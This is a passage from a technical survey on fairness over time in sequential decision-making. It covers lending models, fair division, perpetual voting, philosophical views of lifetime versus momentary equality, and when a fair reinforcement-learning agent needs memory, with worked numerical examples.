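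A made-up example shows how the harm happens. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 1, while a default costs the bank 4 and lowers the score by 2. On average, the bank then profits only from borrowers who are more than 80% likely to repay, but a loan raises the score of any borrower who is more than two-thirds likely to repay. A minority group has 100 applicants, 20 safe (90% likely to repay) and 80 risky (50%). The majority has 1,000 applicants, 600 safe and 400 risky.

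A bank that maximises profit lends only to the safe applicants, who make up 20% of the minority and 60% of the majority. The minority's scores rise by a total of 14 points. Demographic parity requires the bank to close the gap in lending rates. Turning away 400 safe majority applicants would cost it 200, while lending to 40 risky minority applicants costs only 60, so it lends to the 40. They lose half a point each on average, and the minority's scores now fall by a total of 6 points. If the two groups were the same size, it would be cheaper for the bank to turn away safe majority applicants, which would not help the minority either.

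Liu and colleagues proved that both fairness rules can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the scores and the costs. Under a mild assumption, roughly that any loan the bank expects to profit from also helps the borrower, maximising profit never causes a decline. The fairness rules do better if the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, because some of the extra loans then go to people who were already likely to repay. The model follows the groups for only one step and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average.

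Later work has shown that the harm is possible but not inevitable. In simulations with credit data, *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) found that demographic parity hurt the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites a theoretical model in which repeating a short-sighted fair policy leads to stagnation and can widen disparities, and another theoretical study that identifies when the long-run benefits of affirmative action outweigh its initial drawbacks. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) looks across hiring, lending and education and concludes that fairness constraints can help the groups they are meant for, harm them or make no difference, depending on how people respond.

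*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It trains lenders with different fairness goals in Eutopia, a simulated loan market where people grow wealthier when they repay loans and apply less often if the lender keeps refusing people like them. Lenders that aimed for equality of opportunity met the goal early, after which it no longer restrained them and they simply maximised profit. Under these lenders, between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender penalised for the difference in average wealth between the groups closed that gap, served nearly everyone and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

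Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires parity in outcomes, not in decisions. However, their simulator's design favors that conclusion. A default in Eutopia costs the lender money but leaves the borrower no poorer, so generous lending cannot do the damage that it does in Liu and colleagues' model. Palit and colleagues also measured both the lenders' approval rates and the groups' wealth cumulatively, so the comparison is not purely between the short and the long run. The two cases differed in the status function, which recorded loans in one and wealth in the other.

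Other recent studies explain why such problems can be hard to notice. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lending system that satisfies demographic parity at launch but drifts away from it as defaults lower one group's scores. The speed of the drift depends on details such as the approval threshold and the penalty for a default, so the tool runs simulations to find which details matter. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies lending in which the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In a simulated loan market, its method was as fair as a baseline with access to these outcomes, and earned more.

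The problem also arises in healthcare. *MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a treatment algorithm that shares resources equally at diagnosis. Patients with worse access to follow-up care can still end up in worse health.

Short-term standards that take the effects on people into account may avoid the conflict. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) found that "benefit fairness", which concerns how much people gain from a decision, need not conflict with long-term fairness. Another such standard, Equal Improvability, is met when rejected applicants in each group have the same chance of qualifying after a reasonable effort. Chakar, Izbassar and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study*, largely confirmed that it helps in the long run, though complex models tended to overfit.

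Nearly all of this evidence comes from models and simulations because, as Palit and colleagues explain, credit datasets are snapshots taken under a single lending rule, and testing rules on real borrowers would mean using some that researchers expect to hurt them.

### Imposing fairness at every step

One response is to require fairness at each step but let the agent plan ahead within that limit. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, studied an agent that maximises its expected reward over H steps subject to a condition at every step h. For demographic parity the condition is

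P(approve at step h | group α) = P(approve at step h | group β)

and for equality of opportunity both probabilities are for qualified people only. The agent doesn't know at first how people will respond to its decisions. It estimates this by counting what happens over many episodes, and it tolerates small violations that it tightens as the data build up.

Deng and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent's average violation of the constraints shrinks towards zero, as does the reward it loses compared with the best policy that obeys them. Both fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving them takes about eight times as many episodes. The proof assumes that a person has at least some minimum probability of moving from any state to any other in a single step, which is implausible for credit scores.

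They tested the method on the credit scores of Black and White Americans, simplified to five levels, with eight decisions per episode. For a given reward, the method violated fairness less than an alternative that only added a penalty for unfairness to the agent's objective.

The guarantee compares the agent with the best *constrained* policy, so it does not measure how much the constraints reduce the reward. It also does not ensure that either group will prosper. Deng and colleagues say that the harm Liu and colleagues described arises because the lender's reward differs from the borrowers' well-being, and that their method does not solve this. The constraints also apply to groups and not to individuals, so a bank could approve the same 30% of each group at every step.

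Equal rates at every step do not ensure equal rates overall. Suppose a bank approves 50% of qualified applicants from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. Group α has 10 qualified applicants in the first year and 90 in the second, and group β has 90 and then 10. The bank approves 5 + 81 = 86 of α's hundred applicants and 45 + 9 = 54 of β's. A stepwise measure would not show this gap, which arises because most of group β applied in the year with the lower approval rate. Deng and colleagues suggest extending their method to the overall rate, and Lazri and colleagues' simulated environments let researchers measure fairness either way.

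*Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) proposes a compromise in which each decision must be fair to the person concerned when compared with past and current decisions about others, but not with future ones. A customer who complains about today's terms can point to what others got last year, and the company can still offer better terms next year. Requiring fairness across all times would often forbid any change.

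### Being fair each day and overall

When goods can't be split, mathematicians can say quite precisely how much fairness is possible at each step and in the long run at the same time. In *Temporal Fair Division*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024) consider a planner who knows which goods will arrive each day and how much each person values them. The value of a bundle is the sum of the values of the goods in it.

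An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. With one doughnut and two people this is impossible, so researchers usually settle for envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1. If A_i is person i's bundle and v_i gives the value of a bundle to that person, EF1 requires that for every other person j with a non-empty bundle there is some good g in A_j such that

v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j without g)

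In other words, any envy would disappear if one took a single good away from the person envied.

In the cake-and-doughnut example, each day's allocation is EF1 whoever gets the doughnut. But daily EF1 allows one good's worth of envy each day, and the same person can be envious every time. If Alice gets all ten doughnuts, Bob values her pile at 5.0 and his own at 3.0. Removing one doughnut lowers his value for her pile only to 4.5, which is still above 3.0, so the overall allocation isn't EF1.

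Cookson and colleagues therefore ask that each day's allocation be fair and that the total allocation also be fair by the end, or better still, up to each day. Besides EF1, they use three related criteria. SD-EF1 is stricter than EF1 because it must hold for any numerical values consistent with how each person ranks the goods. PROP1 is weaker than EF1. It requires that each of n people could reach at least 1/n of the total value, by their own valuation, if they received one more good. SD-PROP1 requires PROP1 to hold for any values consistent with the rankings. Cookson and colleagues proved that a planner can always achieve the following combinations.

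| Situation | On each day | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| Any people and goods | SD-EF1 | PROP1 at the end |
| Two people | SD-EF1 | EF1 up to each day |
| Everyone ranks the goods alike | SD-EF1 | SD-EF1 at the end |
| The same goods arrive every day | SD-EF1 | SD-PROP1 at the end |

With two people, the planner first divides each day's goods into two bundles so that either person could take either bundle without breaking SD-EF1. She pairs each person's first and second favourites, third and fourth, and so on, then puts the two goods in each pair into different bundles. Such a split always exists because the pairs form chains that alternate between the two people's lists, and a chain can close into a loop only if it has an even number of goods.

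She then goes through the days in order and decides who gets which bundle. If one of the two arrangements causes no envy that day, she chooses it. On other days, whoever is envious so far gets the bundle they prefer. If each person comes to prefer the other's pile, she swaps their bundles for all the days since they were last free of envy. She has to know the future because she plans all of this before anyone receives anything.

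For Alice and Bob, this method alternates who gets the doughnut. Alice's total is 3.5 and Bob's is 4.0, because he likes cake more, but neither prefers the other's pile. Alice must get six doughnuts for their totals to be equal, but five for neither to envy the other, so two people who agree to judge all ten rounds together might still disagree about what is fair.

Stronger guarantees soon become impossible. Cookson and colleagues show this with two people who both value four goods at 4, 3, 2 and 1. The goods worth 4 and 1 arrive on the first day, the 2 on the second and the 3 on the third. To satisfy SD-EF1 up to each day, the planner must give the two best goods so far to different people. The person who doesn't get the 4 must therefore get the 1 on the first day, the 2 on the second and the 3 on the third. That person ends up with three goods, but SD-EF1 requires two each. The final split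 satisfies EF1 at these values, but it would fail if the goods were worth, say, 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7. SD-EF1 requires EF1 to hold at those values too, because they rank the goods in the same order.

With more than two people, even plain EF1 up to each day is sometimes impossible. Cookson and colleagues cite a 2019 proof of this by Jiafan He and others. They leave open whether EF1 on each day and EF1 at the end are always compatible.

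Choi and Li (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Structured Constraints*, studied a stricter condition called EFX, which requires envy to disappear when any one good is removed from the envied person's share, even the least valuable. In one of their proofs, two goods worth 1 each arrive first, followed by one worth, say, 100. At the end, EFX requires one person to have both small goods and the other to have the large one. But after the second good arrives, EFX requires each person to have one small good, so no allocation meets both requirements. Choi and Li also found that EFX up to each day can fail even if the same goods arrive every day, although two people can then always get halfway to it.

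These guarantees depend heavily on knowing which goods will arrive. *Online Fair Division Meets Reordering Buffers* (2026) considers goods that arrive one at a time for two people. A planner who sees the whole sequence can keep the allocation EF1 throughout. If she can see only the next m − 4 of m goods, which is still far more than a real food bank knows about next month's donations, no fixed procedure always succeeds. This holds even when the goods have only three different values.

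### Voting with a memory

Groups that vote repeatedly face a similar conflict. If five friends vote on where to eat every week and three of them always want pizza, the other two, who want noodles, never get them. Each vote is fair by the usual standard of majority rule, but the series as a whole seems unfair. In 2020 the computer scientist Martin Lackner proposed perpetual voting, in which each decision also takes past votes and outcomes into account.

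A simple way to do this is to give more weight to people who have lost more often. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a class of rules in which a voter's weight depends on how many past decisions went against them, and the option with the greatest total weight wins. If each friend's weight is 1 plus their number of past losses, pizza wins the first week by 3 to 2. The noodle fans then have a weight of 2 each and win the second week by 4 to 3. Pizza wins the third week by 6 to 4, and the fourth is a tie at 6 each. Whichever way the tie goes, pizza will have won three times and noodles twice after five weeks, matching the three friends who want pizza and the two who want noodles.

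Lackner called this property simple proportionality, and it applies when preferences stay the same and each voter approves of only one option. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) extends the idea to voters who approve of several options, so that a group with a given percentage of the votes should be able to control the same percentage of the decisions. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2021) examined how simple a rule can be while still meeting basic requirements of this kind.

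Proportionality in the long run still allows long losing streaks, so Lackner also looked at "dry spells", the number of times in a row that a voter can lose. Limiting dry spells is a compromise between fairness at each step and fairness in the long run. The noodle fans never have to wait too long for a win, though they may not win every week or get their exact share every month. According to *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), one purpose of perpetual voting is to keep people taking part by giving them reason to expect a win at some point. The drawback is that the majority doesn't get its way in two weeks out of five.

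### Whole lives or moments

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether equality concerns people's lives as a whole or their situation at particular times. Thomas Nagel took the whole-life view in *Equality and Partiality* (1991). The main argument for this view is that benefits at one time can make up for burdens at another, because the same person receives both. People accept this in their own lives when they study hard now for a better job later. The view also helps explain how policies that treat age groups differently can be fair. Norman Daniels argued in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988) that because everyone ages, a society can spend more on some ages than on others and still treat everyone alike over a lifetime.

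Dennis McKerlie challenged this view in *Equality and Time* (1989). He imagined a society of nobles and peasants who regularly change places. Everyone does equally well over a lifetime, yet at any given time some people live in luxury and others serve them. If that seems objectionable, equality over whole lives cannot be all that matters. McKerlie made a similar point about old people living in misery next to prosperous younger neighbours. This inequality may still be objectionable even if the old were once prosperous and the young will one day be miserable.

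Defenders of the whole-life view can reply that something other than inequality explains these reactions. It may be wrong for nobles to dominate peasants even if the two groups take turns, and there is reason to help people in misery whether or not anyone else is doing better. McKerlie himself later put more weight on helping people who are badly off at a given time than on equality between people at that time.

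The momentary view also counts against compensating people for earlier hardship. Suppose Pat has a hard decade worth 2 while Quinn has a good one worth 8. If Pat gets 8 and Quinn gets 2 in the next decade, their lifetime totals are equal at 10 each. If both get 5 instead, Pat ends up with 7 and Quinn with 13. Someone who cares only about equality at each time has to prefer the second outcome and would regard Pat's good decade in the first as a new injustice. By the same reasoning, the university could never even out the lecturers' loads.

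Larry Temkin, in *Inequality* (1993), distinguished three comparisons: between whole lives, between people at the same time, and between corresponding stages of life, such as one person's old age and another's. These comparisons can give different results. If everyone has a comfortable youth and a poor old age, there is no inequality between whole lives or between corresponding stages, but at any given time the young are better off than the old. Temkin argued that each comparison matters and that the whole-life view alone is too narrow.

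A fairness scheme that combines across time first takes the whole-life view, and one that combines across people first takes the momentary view.

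## When does a fair agent need memory?

If chance affects the outcome of a process, an assessor has to average over its possible runs as well as combine outcomes across people and times. As with the doughnut lottery, she can score each run and then average the scores, which gives the expected welfare, or average each person's returns over the runs and then score those averages, which gives the welfare of expected returns. Whether a fair agent needs memory depends mostly on which she chooses.

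### Three attempts to deliver a doughnut

A robot makes three attempts to deliver a doughnut, and before each one it picks one of two people, A or B. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. Anyone who gets a doughnut eats it at once, so the room looks the same before every attempt. Welfare is the smaller of the two people's doughnut totals. Three doughnuts are too few for both people to get two, so welfare is 1 if each person gets at least one and 0 otherwise. Expected welfare is therefore the probability that both people get a doughnut.

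If the robot tosses a fair coin before each attempt, A gets a doughnut on any given attempt with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A ends up with nothing with probability (3/4)³ = 27/64, and so does B. All three attempts fail with probability (1/2)³ = 8/64. So

P(both get something) = 1 − 27/64 − 27/64 + 8/64 = 18/64 = 9/32

The last term adds back the runs in which nobody gets anything, because the two terms before it both subtract them. A biased coin would do worse.

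A robot with a clock but no memory can follow a timetable, such as A, B, A. A gets at least one doughnut in two attempts with probability 3/4, and B gets one with probability 1/2, so the expected welfare is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. No other timetable does better. Tossing a coin at some steps doesn't help, because the expected welfare is then an average over the fixed timetables the coin might produce.

A robot that remembers who has had a doughnut can keep trying to give one to A until it succeeds, then switch to B. Both people get a doughnut if at least two of the three attempts succeed, which happens in four of the eight equally likely patterns of success and failure. The expected welfare is therefore 1/2. No policy can do better, because serving both people takes at least two successful attempts.

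We can also judge the same policies by the welfare of expected returns. The robot delivers 3 × 1/2 = 3/2 doughnuts on average whatever it does, so the smaller of the two expected totals cannot be more than 3/4. With the coin, each person's expected total is 3 × 1/4 = 3/4. This is the maximum, so memory cannot improve on it.

| Policy | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected returns |
|---|---|---|
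| Coin before each attempt | 9/32 | 3/4 |
| A, B, A | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| A, B, then a coin | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| A until served, then B | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| The same, but a coin decides who goes first | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The robot that remembers but always starts with A does worse on the second measure than the robot that flips a coin and has no memory. The last policy gets the best possible score on both measures.

The second score is never below the first. This is Jensen's inequality, which holds for every concave welfare function W, including the minimum, the Gini function and the geometric mean of the scores. If G is the list of everyone's returns in a run, then

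E[ W(G) ] ≤ W( E[G] )

The two sides are equal when W is the sum, and both are 3/2 here. A utilitarian planner can therefore ignore the distinction, but anyone who cares about equality has to choose between the two measures. Alamdari and colleagues use the first, and their case for memory depends on it.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) found the same gap outside fairness. They studied goals that are non-linear functions of how often an agent visits each state, such as imitating an expert or avoiding risk. Researchers usually optimise these goals for the average over infinitely many runs, but in the paper's example, someone with a trading strategy sees only one run of it. Mutti and colleagues proved that when performance is judged over n runs together, the loss from optimising for infinitely many runs instead is at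 most proportional to 1/√n.

The same is true of the doughnuts. Suppose the same two people meet the robot every afternoon, and the assessor compares their totals over all the afternoons. With the coin, the expected smaller total per afternoon is 0.28 over one afternoon, about 0.60 over ten and about 0.70 over a hundred, approaching a limit of 0.75. Memory matters less as the luck evens out, provided that the same people keep coming back.

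### Why a lottery can replace a memory

Siddique and colleagues' 2020 theorem, that some Markovian policy is always among the best by the second measure, holds because expected returns depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. For an unending process, write

x(s, a) = P(s, a at step 1) + γ·P(s, a at step 2) + γ²·P(s, a at step 3) + …

for the discounted frequency with which the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*. If R_i(s, a) is the average reward that this brings to stakeholder *i*, that stakeholder's expected return is the sum of x(s, a) · R_i(s, a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same frequencies therefore give everyone the same expected return, however differently they work.

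Any policy that uses the history has a memoryless twin with the same frequencies. In each state, the twin picks actions at random in the proportions in which the original takes them:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / (sum of x(s, b) over all actions b)

To see that the frequencies match, consider how often the process reaches each state s′. This frequency is the chance of starting there, plus γ times the flow from everywhere else:

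x(s′) = P(start in s′) + γ · sum of x(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)

These equations have only one solution once the proportions of actions in each state are fixed. The original policy and its twin have the same proportions, so they also have the same solution.

Suppose an adult hands out doughnuts to A and B in turn forever, starting with A, and the discount factor is 0.9. A's return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26, and B's is 0.9 times as much, about 4.74. The memoryless twin gives A each doughnut with probability 5.26/10, or about 53%, so its expected returns are also 5.26 and 4.74. But A's actual return now varies between runs, with a standard deviation of more than 1, whereas under strict turns it is always the same. Welfare computed from expected returns is equal for the two policies despite this difference. By that measure, a fair coin is even better than taking turns, because both people then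 have an expected return of 5.

The theorem allows randomness because the agent may need it. In a room with only one state, a memoryless agent that never randomises gives every doughnut to the same person.

For long-run averages instead of discounted returns, Siddique and colleagues use a slightly different argument, in which the Markovian policy gives every stakeholder at least as much as the original. The theorem therefore holds for any welfare function that never falls when somebody gains. When the process has a fixed end, the agent may also need to know the current step, because it can make sense to plant early on and harvest near the end. Mandal and Gan (2023) use such policies in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They record the frequency of each state and action at each step, and use these frequencies to recover a policy that depends only on the current state and step. This works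 for the minimum, the Gini function and the Nash product.

A policy without memory can still reflect the past, because its designer can account for it in advance. Siddique and colleagues' 2026 paper on fair Pareto-optimal policies gives an example in which two people have received 10 and 0 so far, and the agent can now give them either 0 and 10 or 5 and 5. With Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off person and 0.2 for the other, the first option scores 2 and the second scores 5 if only future rewards count. When past rewards are included, the totals are 10 and 10 for the first option and 15 and 5 for the second. These score 10 and 7, so the first option is better.

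The paper presents this as a reason to use history-dependent policies. It is a reason to count past rewards when choosing a policy, but the policy itself may not need memory. If the two people always have 10 and 0 when the agent reaches this state, a Markovian policy can give them 0 and 10 there. The paper's general proposition, that some history-dependent policy scores at least as high as every Markovian one, is also weaker than it sounds. It must be true because Markovian policies are a special case of history-dependent ones.

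The example shows why an agent shouldn't revise its plan by looking only at the future. Viewed from the start, giving 0 and 10 is best, but an agent that planned afresh on reaching this state would switch to 5 and 5. The 2020 paper makes this point with a three-state example and calls the problem dynamic inconsistency, a term from decision theory. This inconsistency is also why the usual step-by-step method of planning, which assumes that the rest of a good plan is itself a good plan, doesn't work directly for discounted fairness.

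### When every run has to be fair

When each run is scored separately, a fair run can't make up for an unfair one. Fan and colleagues show how much a lack of memory can then lower welfare, using an example that works for any number of people. In the version with three children, a neighbour gives a doughnut to one of them, chosen at random, and leaves. An adult then comes in with two more doughnuts and must give them to two different children. If the adult knows who has already had one, all three children get one each, and the Nash welfare is 1. If not, the adult leaves out the right child only a third of the time. Otherwise one child gets nothing and the Nash welfare is 0, so the expected Nash welfare is 1/3. With n people, it is 1/n without memory and 1 with it.

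A clock doesn't help here, because the neighbour's choice is random. If nothing in the process were random, the designer could work out the best sequence of actions in advance, and the agent could follow it using only a clock. The agent needs memory when two runs can reach the same state at the same time after chance, including the agent's own coin tosses, has given people different amounts in one run than in the other.

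Remembering the running totals is enough to maximize expected welfare, though how much memory they take up is a separate question. Once the totals are part of the state, maximizing expected welfare becomes an ordinary problem with a single reward, and such problems always have an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. An agent may therefore need memory to maximize expected welfare but never needs to randomize, whereas maximizing the welfare of expected returns may require randomizing but never memory.

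Expected welfare is also harder to maximise. Fan and colleagues proved this for the Nash welfare by turning a well-known problem of fair division into a decision process. The problem is to divide m items among n people, each of whom values a bundle at the sum of the values of its items. In the decision process, the agent goes through the items one by one and picks who gets each, so a policy is a way of dividing the items. Earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm can approximate the best division beyond a certain accuracy, assuming the conjecture that P is not equal to NP. The same limit must apply to finding the best policy.

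The difficulty is finding the right division among the nᵐ ways to give m items to n people, which is already about 3.5 billion for 20 items and three people. It doesn't come from a lack of memory, because each item has its own state, so a Markovian policy can describe every division, and nothing in the process is random. Maximizing the welfare of expected returns avoids the problem because a lottery can in effect cut an item into pieces. A 30% chance of getting a bicycle counts as 0.3 of a bicycle, and goods that can be cut are much easier to divide.

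Fan and colleagues' own algorithm settles for a good policy instead of the best. It estimates what each action would bring everyone in future and picks the one with the highest value of

W( total so far + discounted estimate of future rewards )

In the delivery example, suppose one attempt is left and A has had a doughnut. Another attempt for A would give estimated totals of 1.5 for A and 0 for B, while an attempt for B would give 1 and 0.5. The robot tries B because that makes the smaller total higher. If B had received the doughnut instead, the same calculation would favour A.

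Expected welfare also depends on details that don't matter when welfare is computed from expected returns. Mandal and Gan proved that the Nash product is the only measure of expected returns that satisfies four conditions, including that it treats people alike and that the units of each person's reward don't matter. It is unique up to a rescaling that keeps policies in the same order, so the product and the geometric mean, which Fan and colleagues use, rank policies the same way.

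The choice between the product and the geometric mean matters once one averages over runs. Suppose one policy gives two people either 4 each or nothing, with equal probability, and another always gives them 2.5 each. The first policy has the higher average product (8 versus 6.25), but the second has the higher average geometric mean (2.5 versus 2). A designer who chooses a measure of expected welfare is therefore also choosing how much risk people should bear.

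### A limit that must hold at every moment

Memory matters even more when a rule must hold without exception. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) studied agents that must keep their total cost within a budget at every step and in every run. A car needs this kind of rule for fuel, because it stops when the tank is empty, even if its average fuel use is within budget. They proved that agents without memory can do arbitrarily badly, using an example with one state, two steps and two actions.

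In the first step, neither action brings a reward, and each costs the whole budget B with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. In the second step, one action brings a large reward x and costs B, and the other has no reward or cost. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the reward when that cost was zero, which is half the time, so its expected reward is x/2. An agent without memory that takes the reward with probability p has a total cost of 2B with probability p/2. This exceeds the budget, which the rule forbids, so p must be 0 and the agent gets no reward. Its expected loss from lacking memory is therefore x/2, which has no upper limit because x can be arbitrarily large.

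Unfairness might be measured by A's lead over B in doughnuts, with a rule that A may never be more than one ahead. A robot's first delivery to A succeeds half the time, and then A urgently needs a doughnut. If the robot doesn't know whether the first delivery worked, it has to refuse, because another doughnut could put A two ahead.

Limiting the average cost doesn't solve the problem. If the total cost only has to average at most B, the agent can take the reward half the time. The average total is then B/2 + B/2 = B, but in a quarter of the runs the total is 2B. Cutting the average budget to B/2 would prevent these violations, but only by making the agent refuse the reward every time.

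McMahan and Zhu also proved that randomness never helps under such a rule. For any randomised policy that keeps to the budget, some deterministic policy also does and earns at least as much. This matches the general pattern for expected welfare.

A fairness rule usually has to limit the lead in both directions, which requires two budgets, and it can be very hard even to find a policy that obeys both. In the proof, the agent must place each number in a list of whole numbers on one side or the other, and each side's budget is half the total. This amounts to dividing goods of different sizes exactly equally between two people, which is a standard hard problem. It is hard only when the numbers are very large, however. For small whole numbers, such as counts of doughnuts, the method of adding the cost so far to the state finds the best policy efficiently.

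### Does a newer result contradict the 2020 theorem?

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, state that the best policy for the Gini function is generally not Markovian. Umer Siddique is also the first author of the 2020 paper. Both papers give the welfare of expected returns as their goal, so their results, taken at face value, can't both be right.

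The 2026 argument rests on an example in which an agent has one step left and can give one point to either of two people. If their totals so far are 10 and 2, helping the second person gives 10 and 3, while helping the first gives 11 and 2. With weights w₁ for the lower total and w₂ for the higher, these outcomes score 3w₁ + 10w₂ and 2w₁ + 11w₂. The first score is higher by w₁ − w₂, which is positive, so the agent should help the second person. If the totals so far are 2 and 10, it should help the first. The state is the same in both cases, so the best action depends on the history.

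This compares actual totals within a single run, as expected welfare does. To test it against the stated goal, we must specify how the agent could have reached either pair of totals. Suppose each pair has probability 1/2 and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

| Who gets the last point | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected returns |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first person | 5.17 | 6.33 |
| Decided by a coin | 5.17 | 6.50 |
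| Whoever is behind | 5.33 | 6.50 |

Only the last policy needs memory, and it has the highest expected welfare. Every memoryless policy scores 5.17. But if we average the returns before computing welfare, each person's expected return is 6 points before the last step and 6.5 after it, whether the agent tosses a coin or helps whoever is behind. Memory therefore doesn't help, as the 2020 theorem implies. The proposition is correct for expected welfare but not for the paper's own goal.

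The slip is easiest to see in the theorem that follows the proposition. Siddique and colleagues add the running totals to the state and reward each step with the change in welfare that it causes. Over a run these changes add up to the final welfare minus the welfare at the start, so the expected sum is

E[ W(final totals) ] − W(0)

The paper then wrongly says that maximising this is the same as maximising the welfare of expected returns. The two are the same only in special cases, such as when nothing is random or when the same one of the two people is worse off in every run.

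The proposition would hold if the agent replanned at every step, taking the totals so far as given and averaging only over the future, because its choices would then depend on the totals. But this is a third objective, close to the rule in Fan and colleagues' algorithm, and the paper doesn't adopt it.

The mistake does less harm in practice than one might expect. By Jensen's inequality, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns, so raising expected welfare raises a lower bound on the welfare of expected returns. The 2020 paper makes this point about one of its own algorithms, which also optimises expected welfare for practical reasons. Still, the 2026 paper trains its fairness component, which steers an existing policy, on expected welfare but reports the welfare of average returns, applying the Gini function after averaging the returns over 100 runs.

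Siddique and colleagues prefer the welfare of expected returns. They say that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness, because the welfare function is non-linear. Fan and colleagues prefer expected welfare because of the same non-linearity. The two groups disagree about what people are owed, so the mathematics doesn't show which of them is right.

### Fair chances or fair results

The economist Peter Diamond made the classic case for fair chances in 1967. He was replying to John Harsanyi, who had argued that a society should rank risky policies by their expected value, as a rational individual would. In Diamond's example, one policy is certain to benefit A and leave B with nothing, and under the other, a coin toss decides which of them benefits. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better, because it gives B a fair chance.

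Expected welfare cannot rank the coin toss above favouritism, as he does. If the good is a single doughnut, the smaller total is 0 whoever gets it, so the coin and favouritism both score 0. The same problem arises with any welfare function that treats A and B alike, because an average over runs cannot exceed the best run's score, so a coin toss can never score higher than both of its possible results. The welfare of expected returns, however, gives the coin 1/2 and favouritism 0. The difference matters for indivisible goods such as a donated kidney or a place at a popular school.

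The case for fair results is that people have to live with what they actually get. Fan and colleagues want to avoid calling a policy fair when it is fair only on average and unfair in every run. In an extreme case, an adult draws lots once among three children and gives the winner all 24 doughnuts. Each child can expect eight, so on average this gets the same perfect score as giving them eight each, even though two children get nothing and few parents would accept it.

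Either measure can give bad results when applied without limit. In Fan and colleagues' example, a lottery gives one of two people 1 and the other nothing, while a safe policy gives each of them slightly less than 0.5. The lottery scores higher on the Nash welfare of expected returns, even if the safe policy gives each person 0.499. The safe policy scores higher on expected Nash welfare, but it would still do so if it gave each person only 0.01, although the lottery would then distribute fifty times as much in total.

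A lottery is easiest to defend when it decides only what the agent cannot share out equally. In the delivery example, the robot does best on both measures if it tosses a coin to decide who goes first and then remembers who has had a doughnut. It also matters whether the same people face the lottery repeatedly. If two neighbours face the same lottery every week, their shares of the wins gradually approach their chances of winning. A country that loses a one-off draw for vaccine has no later draw to make up for the loss, even if the results are equal on average over thousands of simulated runs.

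An agent that gives people fair chances may need to remember that it has done so, if it reconsiders its decisions as it goes along. Mark Machina described the problem in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. She tosses the coin, and Abigail wins. Benjamin could now point out that she prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, and ask her to toss again. If she looks only at the future, she has to agree, and she will have to agree again after every toss.

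Machina answers that Benjamin has already had his chance, and that this still counts after he has lost. A program can respect that earlier chance by choosing its policy at the start and keeping to it, as the 2020 theorem assumes. A program that replans at every step would need to remember the toss. A tally of treats would not be enough, because Benjamin's total is zero whether or not anyone tossed a coin.

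## How much does the agent have to remember?

The delivery robot that tries A until it succeeds and then switches to B only has to remember whether A has had a doughnut yet. A robot that keeps exact totals for years would have to store numbers with no upper limit. Alamdari and colleagues worked out which kinds of fairness an agent can track with a fixed amount of memory.

### Adding a memory to the state

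Alamdari and colleagues define a memory augmentation as a triple ⟨M, m₀, μ⟩. M is a finite set of memory states, m₀ is the initial memory state, and μ is a fixed update rule. When the agent takes action *a* and the process moves to state s′, the memory changes from m to

m′ = μ(m, a, s′)

The agent now sees the augmented state ⟨s, m⟩. The memory has no effect on the world, so the probability of reaching ⟨s′, m′⟩ is the original P(s′ | s, a) if m′ is the memory that the rule produces, and zero otherwise. The blackboard tally for the 24 doughnuts is such a memory. It starts at (0, 0, 0), and its rule adds one to the count of whoever gets the next doughnut. The agent can read everyone's status directly from the tally.

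A single bit of memory can be enough. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) consider a process with two states that gives a reward only for the first visit to the second state. Adding a bit that records whether that state has already been visited produces an enlarged process with four states, in which the reward depends only on the current state. Because the bit's update rule is deterministic, each history of the original process matches exactly one history of the enlarged process. A policy for the enlarged process is therefore also a history-dependent policy for the original, with the same value. Thiébaux and colleagues warn that designing such a memory by hand can be very difficult, and that a needlessly large one slows down many planning methods.

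### When the status is not enough

Even if the agent can see everyone's status, the best policy may still depend on the history, because the fairness scheme may combine statuses from different times. In the vaccine example, overall unfairness is lower for the schedule ABBA than for ABAB, and lower for BAAB than for BABA. The totals are level after two shipments in all four schedules, so the agent also has to remember who received the first shipment.

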